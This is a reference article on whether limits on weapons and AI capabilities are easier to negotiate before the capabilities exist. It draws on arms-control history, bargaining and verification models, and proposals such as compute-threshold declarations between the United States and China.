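# Whether limits on AI capabilities are easier or harder to negotiate before the capabilities exist

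## What a pre-emptive limit is and what counts as success

A pre-emptive limit is an agreed restriction on a weapon or military capability that does not yet exist or is not yet widely used. Governments have tried such limits since at least 1868, when 19 states renounced small exploding bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons, and in 1995 states outlawed lasers designed to blind people permanently. Some governments and researchers now want early limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists disagree about whether acting before a capability exists makes a limit easier or harder to negotiate.

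Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards, give reasons why limits may be easier or harder to negotiate early. Early on, no army has built the weapon into its forces or relies on it for security, and no office inside a defence ministry has an interest in defending it. But nobody knows how well the weapon will work either, so a government cannot tell what it would be giving up. Because of this uncertainty, a state that fears an arms race may want to agree on a limit early, while one that suspects it is close to a war-winning technology may prefer to wait.

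The current debate on AI shows the same split. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the room for restraint shrinks considerably once laboratories have released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins by observing that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. If that is their motive, the case for acting early is weaker than it looks, since a government can be as attached to a weapon it expects to have as to one it owns. A blog post on autonomous weapons published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) took a position in between. It argued that a ban has the best chance in a "viability window", when manufacture and use look imminent, because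 the fear of rapid spread then gives campaigners an urgency they otherwise lack.

### Arms control and the stages at which it applies

*An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen 2009) defines arms control as any agreement by which states regulate some part of their military capability or potential. The idea took its modern form around 1960. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces the best-known statement of it, by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They argued in 1961 that enemies also share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on preparing for one, and keeping it smaller if it comes.

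Arms control in that sense may leave arsenals as they are or even, as Larsen points out, let some categories grow if that makes war in a crisis less likely. Disarmament, by contrast, aims to reduce or abolish weapons. Altmann notes in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* that no authority stands above states to regulate military technology, so limits require voluntary agreement and hold only while each side prefers shared restraint to open competition.

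The agreement does not have to be a treaty. Larsen counts unilateral steps and unspoken cooperation as arms control, and Scharre and Lamberth cite American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons as a case with no formal agreement. Such cases are hard to use as evidence because, without a written agreement to compare conduct against, an outsider can hardly tell whether the two countries had a mutual understanding or each decided separately that the weapon was not worth the money. The restraint was also partial at best, since both countries tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

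A limit can apply at several stages in a weapon's life. The earliest is access to the underlying technology, as in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them. A ban can also leave the technology unrestricted but forbid states to develop the weapon, as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines does. It can forbid production, as the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention did for poison gas, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Other agreements allow the weapon but cap its numbers, as the Washington Naval Treaty did for battleships in 1922. Some restrict only use in war. Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, governments promised not to use poison gas but could still make and store it.

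A cap on numbers means little for a weapon that does not exist yet, because there is nothing to count. A rule about use restricts a government least when it signs, because research can continue, but the rule comes under strain during a war, which is the worst time. A limit on access or development constrains states sooner. It also affects laboratories and factories that may serve civilian purposes, so a government will want to know a good deal about the future weapon before accepting such a limit.

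### When a limit counts as pre-emptive

Writers also use the terms "ex ante regulation" and "preventive arms control". Shaw and colleagues prefer "anticipatory arms control", by which they mean restraining a technology before it takes forms that are military or hard to restrict. For a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace institute, classified weapons regulation by when it is introduced. Regulation is *ex ante* if it comes before anyone has used the weapon in battle, *in media res* if it comes while the weapon is new and not yet widely used, and *post facto* if it comes after wide use over a sustained period. Pre-emptive limits, as defined above, include all *ex ante* regulation and some from early in the *in media res* period.

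Real cases are harder to classify. The ban on blinding lasers is the standard example of a successful pre-emptive ban, yet by early 1995, months before states adopted it, sellers were advertising two types of laser weapon that could blind soldiers. The ban came early relative to the weapons' use in battle but rather late in their development. Negotiators who limit a prototype generally know that the weapon is possible but not how armies will use it.

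The exploding bullets of 1868 were further along in development. Their designers first meant them for use against ammunition wagons, but by 1867 they had a version that would burst on contact with something as soft as a human body, and the Russian government offered to renounce it if others did the same. The weapon existed and its effect on a wounded man was known, but it was still unclear whether armies would adopt it widely.

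Balloons are a different case because the technology was already old. France had set up a military balloon corps in the 1790s, a century before the Hague conference, but the 1899 declaration dealt with a use of balloons that had hardly any history. When a limit concerns a new use of an existing technology, only the use is open to negotiation. Much military AI fits this description, since the software often already has civilian uses.

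Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes states still weighing whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons while these weapons cause daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A treaty signed now would come too late to be *ex ante* in Renic's sense, but it could still be pre-emptive for more capable systems that no army has fielded.

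### Signature, restraint and duration

Negotiability means how likely the states that matter are to agree on a limit that would change what they do. The requirement that the limit change their behavior is the most important part of this definition, because writers on arms control often conflate three outcomes that can occur separately: states sign an agreement, the agreement restrains them, and it lasts.

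Signature is the easiest of these to observe and the least informative. The Hague conference of 1899 banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In the First World War, Germany made early use of gas released from canisters, which the text did not cover. It also matters who signs. According to *Theoretical foundations*, a chapter of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions have not curbed the widespread use of either in Ukraine. Each treaty has more than a hundred parties, but Russia has joined neither.

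Commentators disagree about how to judge such treaties. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, thinks it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that produce or use the weapon stay outside it. But the post that the ICRC published argued that early regulation of autonomous weapons would be worth having even without the United States and Russia, because it would go a long way toward stigmatising the weapons. Stigma may in time restrain states that have not joined, but until it does, such a treaty has achieved little beyond being signed.

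Restraint is harder to prove. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful only if it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, though they allow for some violations because most agreements have some. Applying this test requires comparing what states did with what they would have done without the agreement. A government that promises not to build something it never wanted will keep its promise without changing its behavior, so perfect compliance doesn't prove that a treaty worked. This is a persistent problem with the evidence on early bans, because nobody can be sure what the signatories would have built.

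Limits also differ in how long they last. Shaw and colleagues record that New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. Some limits end on a date the parties agreed in advance, as the five-year ban on bombing from balloons did, while others collapse because technology or politics has changed. Scharre and Lamberth still see value in temporary agreements, which seems right, because several years of restraint are worth something even if no more follow.

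How much a limit is worth depends partly on what one wants from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims. People who seek disarmament can welcome a narrow treaty as a first step, and many of them praise the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, although it covered only land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and bound only two countries. People who seek stability, meaning a military balance in which nobody gains by striking first, want fixed commitments and tend to regard ending one as a mistake. A government that seeks advantage wants the limit to restrict its rival more than itself. For example, in the naval treaties between the world wars, the United States and Britain held Japan to six-tenths of their own strength.

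Two parties can therefore accept the same facts about a treaty and disagree about whether it succeeded. An observer can still ask whether states agreed, whether their conduct changed and for how long, without first deciding which aim was the right one.

### Military value, reliability and controllability

Early limits may succeed or fail because of their timing or because of which weapons states chose to limit early. Separating these explanations requires careful attention to what makes a weapon attractive.

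Military value is what a state expects to gain from having a weapon, compared with the alternatives open to it. Scharre and Lamberth treat it as the most important influence on whether states want a limit at all. Even a destructive weapon may have little military value if a cheaper one does the same work. Military value may be high for a modest weapon that is the only one able to reach the target.

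Reliability is how often a system does what its makers built it to do, under the conditions in which people use it. Controllability is whether the user can direct, confine and stop the system and its effects. A system can have either one without the other, though people tend to confuse them in ordinary speech. A well-made firework rocket is reliable because it goes up almost every time, but nobody can steer it or call it back once the fuse has burned down. A gardener can shut off a hose at any time, even if its worn nozzle often misses the flowerbed.

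Neither property determines a weapon's military value. An army may value an unreliable missile if it has no other way to hit a distant port, and may have no use for a reliable poison that drifts over ground its own troops must cross. The properties also matter for different reasons when states negotiate. Scharre and Lamberth weigh military value against what they call a weapon's perceived horribleness, which includes indiscriminate harm to civilians. A weapon may do such harm because it is inaccurate or because nobody can confine its effects. Engineers can often fix inaccuracy, which makes the weapon more attractive to the armies that might have given it up. But some weapons, such as contagious diseases, may be inherently hard to confine.

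Before a weapon exists, negotiators can only forecast all of this. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 correctly expected bombing from the air to cause trouble, but did not fully foresee how little defenders could do about it.

### The AI limits in question

Few people expect states to keep AI out of warfare altogether. Scharre and Lamberth say that would be like states pledging in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology, and point out that many military applications will be dull, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance. They see more hope for limits on particular uses.

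Some proposals concern autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. States discuss these weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. Other proposals would keep AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons. After a conference in California in April 2026, the organisers, Shaw and colleagues among them, issued principles that include meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every passage on AI from the draft final document, and the conference then failed to agree on one.

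Limits on frontier AI are different in kind. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

Proposals to limit AI capabilities usually do so by limiting compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, in buildings whose size and electricity supply are hard to hide. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines one possible agreement, under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and would prohibit undeclared runs of that size. Both could continue developing AI with less fear of surprise. Daley calls this a weaker agreement than a cap on capability and says compute is only a stand-in for capability, because better algorithms can get more ability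 from the same number of chips and a model can gain new abilities from extra computation while it is running, without new training.

An agreement on autonomous weapons or nuclear launch could name the military act it forbids. A compute threshold instead applies during training, before developers know everything the model will be able to do, and it covers both commercial products and military programs.

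## When rivals prefer a mutual limit to competition

Governments that expect to fight each other can still both gain from an agreement. Game theorists call a contest zero-sum when one side can gain only what the other loses. The early article *The Future of Arms Control* treats military preparations, and even war, as contests that are not zero-sum, because both sides can lose. If two countries double their fleets at the same pace, the balance between them stays the same and both have spent heavily.

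Schelling and Halperin based their 1961 account of arms control on the observation that rivals can prefer a mutual limit to competition. They treated arms control as a branch of military strategy, so a government could negotiate with an enemy for the same reason it bought weapons. Suppose each of two countries could destroy the other's missiles on the ground by firing first. In a crisis, both would feel pressure to fire. Each would be safer if the other's missiles were harder to hit, because a rival confident that its missiles would survive an attack could wait.

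Whether two governments share an interest in a mutual limit depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. In the case theorists study most, the prisoner's dilemma, each government would most like to be the only one with the weapon. Its second choice is that neither side has it, its third is that both do, and its last is that only the rival does. Each government is better off arming, whatever the other does, but if both arm, they get their third choice when they could have had their second.

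If one government would rather see both sides armed than neither, the rivals are in what theorists call deadlock, and better drafting will not help. A weapon that is also useful against third countries may produce this preference, since its owner is better off even when the main rival has it too. Daley argues that, for AI, verification cannot create an interest in restraint that the parties lack. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise asks why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how to enforce what they agree.

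### Enforcing a deal and bargaining over it

With no authority above them, states have to punish breaches of an arms agreement themselves. Reciprocity is restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to answer a breach in kind. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in reply. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war.

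A government that cheats gains now but loses later, so reciprocity works only if governments care enough about the future. Political scientists call this concern for the future the "shadow of the future". By the 1980s, many of them held that a longer shadow makes cooperation more likely.

Fearon accepted this as an account of enforcement, but pointed out that states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one. Negotiators can write an arms treaty in many ways, and the parties will disagree about which is best even if each would prefer any of them to none. His model therefore has two stages. In the first, two states hold out for different versions of a deal, and both go without the benefits of an agreement until one gives way. In the second, they carry out the version they settled on, and either can cheat for a while before the other notices.

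Patience helps in the second stage and hurts in the first. If a treaty will govern relations for decades, getting the better version is worth a great deal, and a patient government loses little by waiting another year for it. Let *x* and *y* be what one state would get each year from its preferred version and from the other one, with the two states' yearly benefits adding up to 1. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which both discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ what each loses per year without an agreement. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is

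(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In Fearon's numerical example, the better version of the agreement is worth 20 per cent more to a state than the worse one. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, even if the states bargain in the most wasteful way the model allows, they agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average delay is one year. With the same bargaining and a discount rate of 1 per cent, the average delay is ten years.

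The effect also appears when the gains from cooperation will end on a known date. Parties settle sooner when that date is closer. By this logic, a limit with an expiry clause should be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, because each side's concessions are temporary. The five-year ban on bombing from balloons fits this pattern, but a single case is weak evidence.

Fearon interprets the early Cold War as a standoff of this sort. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it without getting much in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet side to tire first. This is a preliminary reading of one case. The theory is also less definite when states can offer compromises instead of choosing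 between two fixed texts. In some such models the parties agree immediately, while in others long delays still occur.

In Fearon's model, governments that expect to be unable to enforce any agreement have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to make verification possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or stay away. Hard bargaining over terms is therefore a sign that the parties expect the result to bind them. An easy negotiation is ambiguous, because the parties may have had little to disagree about or may not have expected anyone to be held to the text. This ambiguity matters for early bans, many of which look easy to negotiate in retrospect.

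### Why inspections keep agreements rare

Most states arm without any agreed limit. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this incomplete. A state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in, and fear of cheating does not explain why states so often refuse to do so.

One obstacle to agreeing on limits is that inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out what else is there and how one might attack it. The security a state loses by revealing what inspectors need to see is called the transparency cost.

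In the model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. The watcher rewards restraint with a better settlement of whatever the two are disputing, and withdraws the reward if it catches the other cheating. The authors' condition for a deal to hold is easier to read in simplified notation. Let *p* be the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, *q* the chance that the watcher detects work that has not yet succeeded, and *m* the cost of the work. *G* is how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than under punishment, *S* is the total value that the deal saves the two sides, and *d* is the weight that next period's payoffs carry today. A deal can hold if

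*d*[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *dpG* − *m*.

The left side is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light. A finished weapon always comes to light, because its owner wants to bargain with it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises *q*, so the deal fails if monitoring falls below a minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which the watcher learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing the watcher could exploit, there would be no maximum, and the two states could find a workable deal however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results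 hold when both states can arm.

An agreement needs more monitoring when successful cheating would make more difference. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban on all of them, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the rival has none. This is a problem for pre-emptive bans, which set the limit at zero. Sufficient monitoring is also harder to achieve when the banned item resembles civilian goods, as is the case with AI.

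Coe and Vaynman examine three rivalries that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards where spies and journalists could see them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, because conscripts and aircraft factories could move quickly from civilian to military work. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as the Allies had done in Germany after 1919. But British ministers feared that inspections would expose what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

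In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security service that had hidden the programmes and also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

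The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without opening every missile site to inspection. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms themselves. In the later talks, they asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

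These cases support Coe and Vaynman's claim that the transparency cost is a serious obstacle, but they are weaker evidence that it is the main one. Fearon agrees that the difficulty of monitoring blocked some Cold War agreements, including a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for such a ban and the United States asked for seven. But Fearon doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle to arms control in the 1950s, when Dulles was content to let the arms race continue. Coe and Vaynman's model cannot settle the matter, because in it one state makes offers that the other can only accept or reject, which rules out the long standoffs that Fearon describes. The documents do not settle it either. Fearon observes that American officers who disliked the terms of SALT I, the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, often complained about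 verification because it was a respectable objection.

### Whether arms control works only where nobody needs it

The strategist Colin Gray drew a harsher conclusion in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). He argued that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on any that matters, so meaningful agreements are possible only between states that hardly need them. A 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites Gray and similarly argues that hostile governments will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. It adds that officials in Washington tend to overlook violations and keep observing agreements their opponents have abandoned, because they are anxious to protect the negotiating process.

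Even Scharre and Lamberth, who favour arms control, accept part of this. They say states need arms control most during war or intense military competition, when trust and coordination are hardest to achieve.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, answer that states have signed agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. They also think Gray's side overstates how much trust an agreement requires, since a government needs only to believe that its rival benefits from the deal. Their chief example from a tense period, the 1987 missile treaty, is weaker than they suggest. The talks made no progress in the worst years and succeeded after Mikhail Gorbachev's government changed its mind about inspections. The partial test ban of 1963 is a better example, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

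Analysts also disagree about how to respond to cheating. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Egel and Vaynman point out that the treaty survived, that the two countries went on to sign new ones, and that even an agreement one party is violating can provide useful information. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that this kind of patience damages American security. The theory of reciprocity partly supports the institute's view, because a threat to respond in kind does not restrain anyone if the injured party never carries it out.

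Gray's claim does not always hold. Enemies that disagree about nearly everything can still both lose from a particular arms race, and good monitoring can largely substitute for trust. The strongest counterexample is the naval treaties, which held down spending on large warships for over a decade, even though admiralties prized these ships and some of the powers involved later fought each other. Still, his claim fits much of the record as an account of what usually happens. States agree most readily when cheating would gain little or would be detected quickly, and many of those agreements change little.

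### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for this reference, not a result from the literature. Two states have agreed not to build a weapon. In each period, a state that holds the weapon alone gains *a*. If both hold it, each loses *c*, which covers the price of the weapons and the added danger. If neither holds it, both get 0. A state that cheats holds the weapon alone for *k* periods before the other finds out, and from then on both are armed permanently. The discount factor *d*, which is below 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

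A state that complies gets 0 for ever. A cheat gains *a* for *k* periods and then loses *c* in every later period, which is worth

[*a*(1 − *dᵏ*) − *c dᵏ*] / (1 − *d*)

in total. Compliance pays if this is no more than 0, and that is so when

*dᵏ* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *c*).

Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal is the same in continuous time, if complying brings a state nothing beyond 0.

If *d* = 0.9, *c* = 3 and *a* = 2, the threshold is 0.4. Since 0.9⁸ is about 0.43 and 0.9⁹ about 0.39, the deal holds as long as detection takes no more than 8 periods. If the weapon is more valuable, with *a* = 8, the threshold rises to about 0.73 and detection can take no more than 3 periods. If the rivals are more patient, with *d* = 0.95 and *a* = 2, detection can take up to 17 periods.

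Suppose that inspections cost each state *t* per period for as long as the deal lasts. A complying state then gets −*t* per period, and a cheating state also pays *t* until it is caught. The threshold becomes *a*/(*a* + *c* − *t*), and the deal is worth having only if *c* is greater than *t*. With *a* = 2, *c* = 3 and *t* = 1, the deal holds only if cheating is detected within 6 periods. If ordinary intelligence would detect it within 8 periods, the states are better off without inspectors. If it would take longer, inspections must detect it within 6.

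Coe and Vaynman regard the cost of inspections as usually negligible compared with the cost of arming, so *t* mainly represents lost security. Treating *t* as a steady loss is a simplification, because the danger they describe is what the other side might do with the information inspections reveal.

Finally, if the weapon mattered a tenth as much, *a* and *c* would both be a tenth as large. The threshold without inspections would still be 0.4, but inspections at *t* = 1 would be worse than the arms race they would prevent.

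| Weapon | *a* | *c* | *t* | Threshold | Longest detection time that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate value, no inspections | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 8 periods |
| High value, no inspections | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.73 | 3 periods |
| Moderate value, inspections | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| Low value, no inspections | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 8 periods |
| Low value, inspections | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | none | no deal worth having |

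A state gives up little when it renounces a weapon of low value. The temptation to cheat does not shrink in proportion, because the punishment for cheating, a race in the same unimportant weapon, is also milder. Inspections could expose secrets on military bases, and those secrets are just as valuable to a spy when the banned weapon is unimportant. Low value therefore favours bans without inspections. Such a ban can hold if other governments would learn of a breach soon enough by their own means. Otherwise it depends largely on the signatories' lack of interest in the weapon, which may change.

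All this assumes that *a* and *c* fall together. A weapon might give its sole owner little advantage while an arms race in it remained expensive or dangerous, as with weapons that endanger their own users. With *a* = 0.2 and *c* still at 3, detection could take 26 periods. An "unattractive" weapon could be one with a low *a*, a low *c* or both, but a ban is easier to keep only when *a* alone is low.

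### What the example leaves out

The example has two states, but most proposed limits on new weapons involve more. Egel and Vaynman distinguish specific reciprocity, in which each party responds directly to the other's conduct, from the diffuse reciprocity of a large treaty, whose members commit to a general standard. They think large treaties suit problems that could arise anywhere and rules that demand little of most members. According to Fearon, a large membership can also speed up agreement, because a state that holds out against many others risks seeing them settle without it. But this risk puts little pressure on states whose participation is essential, which usually include the leading developers of a new weapon.

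Power is rarely equal either. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer and tends to get the terms it wants, but a lopsided deal is then harder to enforce because the disadvantaged side has more reason to cheat. Powerful states may also use agreements against third parties. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The example has no side payments, whereas in Coe and Vaynman's model the watching state can offer concessions on other matters in return for restraint. The example also ignores what the victim loses while only the cheating state has the weapon. That loss doesn't affect the temptation to cheat, but it may determine whether a cautious government signs.

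Officials who gain from a weapon may resist a limit that would benefit their country. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders in the 1980s came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Transparency had looked more damaging than it was because the people who assessed the damage stood to lose from inspections.

Of the factors the example omits, norms are the hardest to quantify. A government that thinks a weapon shameful may value it at less than its military advantage, which lowers *a*. A promise may also constrain governments in its own right. Fearon cites the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who doubted that governments would work so hard to negotiate treaties if they did not expect the obligations to constrain them. In the example, a single breach ends all restraint, but Egel and Vaynman note that the Syrian government's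 use of poison gas, in violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention, did not lead many other states to follow.

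## Whether militarily unattractive weapons are easier to ban

In a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, M. W. Royse compared the weapons that the Hague peace conferences had condemned with those they had left alone. The conferences condemned expanding and explosive bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and free balloons, which he thought useless. They let armies go on using high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes. Royse concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness".

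Crootof (2015) quotes the passage in a law review article on autonomous weapons and thinks later practice has partly confirmed it. If Royse was right, advocates of early limits should start with capabilities that armies do not much want, though such a ban may change very little.

### Three modern accounts

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) examined thirteen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs, and identified six features that seem to affect whether states accept limits. He thinks effectiveness may be the most important. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies who were previously out of reach, as portable incendiaries do with troops in fortifications, or because it is powerful enough to win a war. The other features are how novel the weapon is, how far armies have already built it into their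 operations, whether field hospitals can treat its wounds by their usual methods, whether it threatens those whose power rests on older technology, and how notorious it is with the public.

Crootof worked from nine commonly cited attempts to ban weapons, and counts a ban as successful only if states enact it and it limits the weapon's use. She lists eight factors. A ban has better prospects if the weapon is ineffective, if other weapons can do the same job, if the prohibition is clear and narrow, if earlier law covers something similar, and if campaigners have raised public concern. She also includes unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, but has reservations about both because advocates of bans claim them for nearly every weapon. Her last factor is commitment from enough states, including those that make or use the weapon. This factor explains little, because commitment is close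 to what the other seven are supposed to predict.

According to Crootof, most of the failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that were, at the time, the only means of achieving some effect.

Scharre and Lamberth regrouped these factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its horribleness. Feasibility depends on how many states have to take part and whether they can agree on a clear limit, keep their own forces within it and see whether others do the same. The framework covers more cases than Royse's claim, including limits that states sincerely wanted but could not keep. But it is also harder to disprove, because almost any outcome will fit some combination of value, horribleness and feasibility.

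All three accounts come from reading historical cases, not from statistics. Crootof warns that she may be oversimplifying and does not rank her factors. Watts concedes that politics, culture or even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon itself. Their agreement on effectiveness is also weaker support than it looks, because eight of Crootof's nine cases have their own sections in Watts's survey, and Scharre and Lamberth built their framework on Crootof's and Watts's accounts.

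### The record of past attempts

Scharre and Lamberth summarise the history in a table with 44 entries, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and give a verdict on each. The wording varies, so grouping the verdicts takes some judgement.

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 14 | Poisoned bullets, weapons on the moon, blinding lasers |
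| Mixed, or successful with exceptions | 15 | Biological weapons, spread of nuclear weapons, cluster munitions |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbow, submarine warfare, bombing of undefended cities |
| Short-lived | 3 | Bombing from balloons, size of navies |
| Collapsed after a time | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows, fire-tipped weapons |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 29 succeeded at least in part. That share is surprisingly high, given that Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception among competing states. It is high because the table leaves out weapons that no one tried to control, which are the majority.

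The table has no column for military value, so it cannot test Royse's claim directly, but the 14 plain successes offer some support for it. Five keep weapons out of particular places: Antarctica, outer space, the moon, the seabed and the nuclear-free zones. Seven more concern weapons or methods that few armies thought essential, such as poison, serrated bayonets and fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Only two involve weapons of obvious importance. One is Japan's restriction of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, a case of a government disarming its own subjects. The other is the series of caps on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the last of which, New START, expired after Scharre and Lamberth wrote.

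The six failures mostly involved weapons that armies were keen to use. Scharre and Lamberth offer another explanation for some of them, that the rules were too complicated. States tried to allow bombers and submarines to attack only certain targets, then widened the list in wartime. They suggest that a total ban might have held better. But governments probably wrote partial rules because they wanted to keep the weapons. States attempted a total ban on submarines in the early 1920s, and it never took effect.

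### Blinding lasers

Scharre and Lamberth count the 1995 ban on blinding lasers among the clear successes, and it is the best modern case for Royse's claim. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and find targets. In 1988 Sweden proposed banning all use of lasers as anti-personnel weapons, first informally in Geneva and then at a UN special session in New York. The proposal failed both times, according to a document reproduced in the ICRC's casebook.

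Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to diplomats, describes what happened next. The ICRC convened four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, and later ran a publicity campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It warned governments that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. Some experts had estimated that the rich countries' monopoly would last 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. The organization campaigned for the ban, so it has an interest in this account, but a general could accept the argument about cheap copies without any humanitarian feeling.

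The United States had invested in blinding laser technology and changed its position late. In September 1995, shortly after the Pentagon announced a new policy against blinding lasers, the American delegation told the CCW review conference that it would join the consensus if the text did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical equipment. States adopted the ban on 13 October.

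The text met that condition. It forbids lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the eye without magnifying optics. It does not cover incidental blinding when an army uses lasers for another lawful purpose, or lasers that dazzle people temporarily. American troops in Iraq used dazzlers in 2006 against drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints. Crootof thinks much of the ban's success came from states still having other ways to disable an enemy soldier.

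The physical weapon was much the same in 1995 as in 1988. Several other things had changed, including the campaign and the end of the Cold War, but the proposal was also narrower. Sweden had first asked governments to give up every laser aimed at people, while the final text covered only one effect. Royse's claim therefore fits this case better if "effectiveness" refers to whatever the text forbids rather than to the whole technology.

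### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning them, which has been in force since 2021. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference to nuclear weapons' greater military value.

Gas has some military value, since the mere threat of it makes enemy troops wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. Scharre and Lamberth think that for most governments, the suffering gas causes and the fear of being gassed in return outweigh these benefits. Nazi Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against powers that could retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth's later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a broader study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states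 from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other.

Once both armies use gas, both fight in masks and neither gains much. Nuclear weapons are different, because a government may value them most when its enemy has them too. Watts notes that even nuclear states that doubt these weapons could win a war regard them as the only effective deterrent. This is close to the deadlock described earlier. Royse's claim would be more precise if it were about how much a state values a weapon when its rivals also have it.

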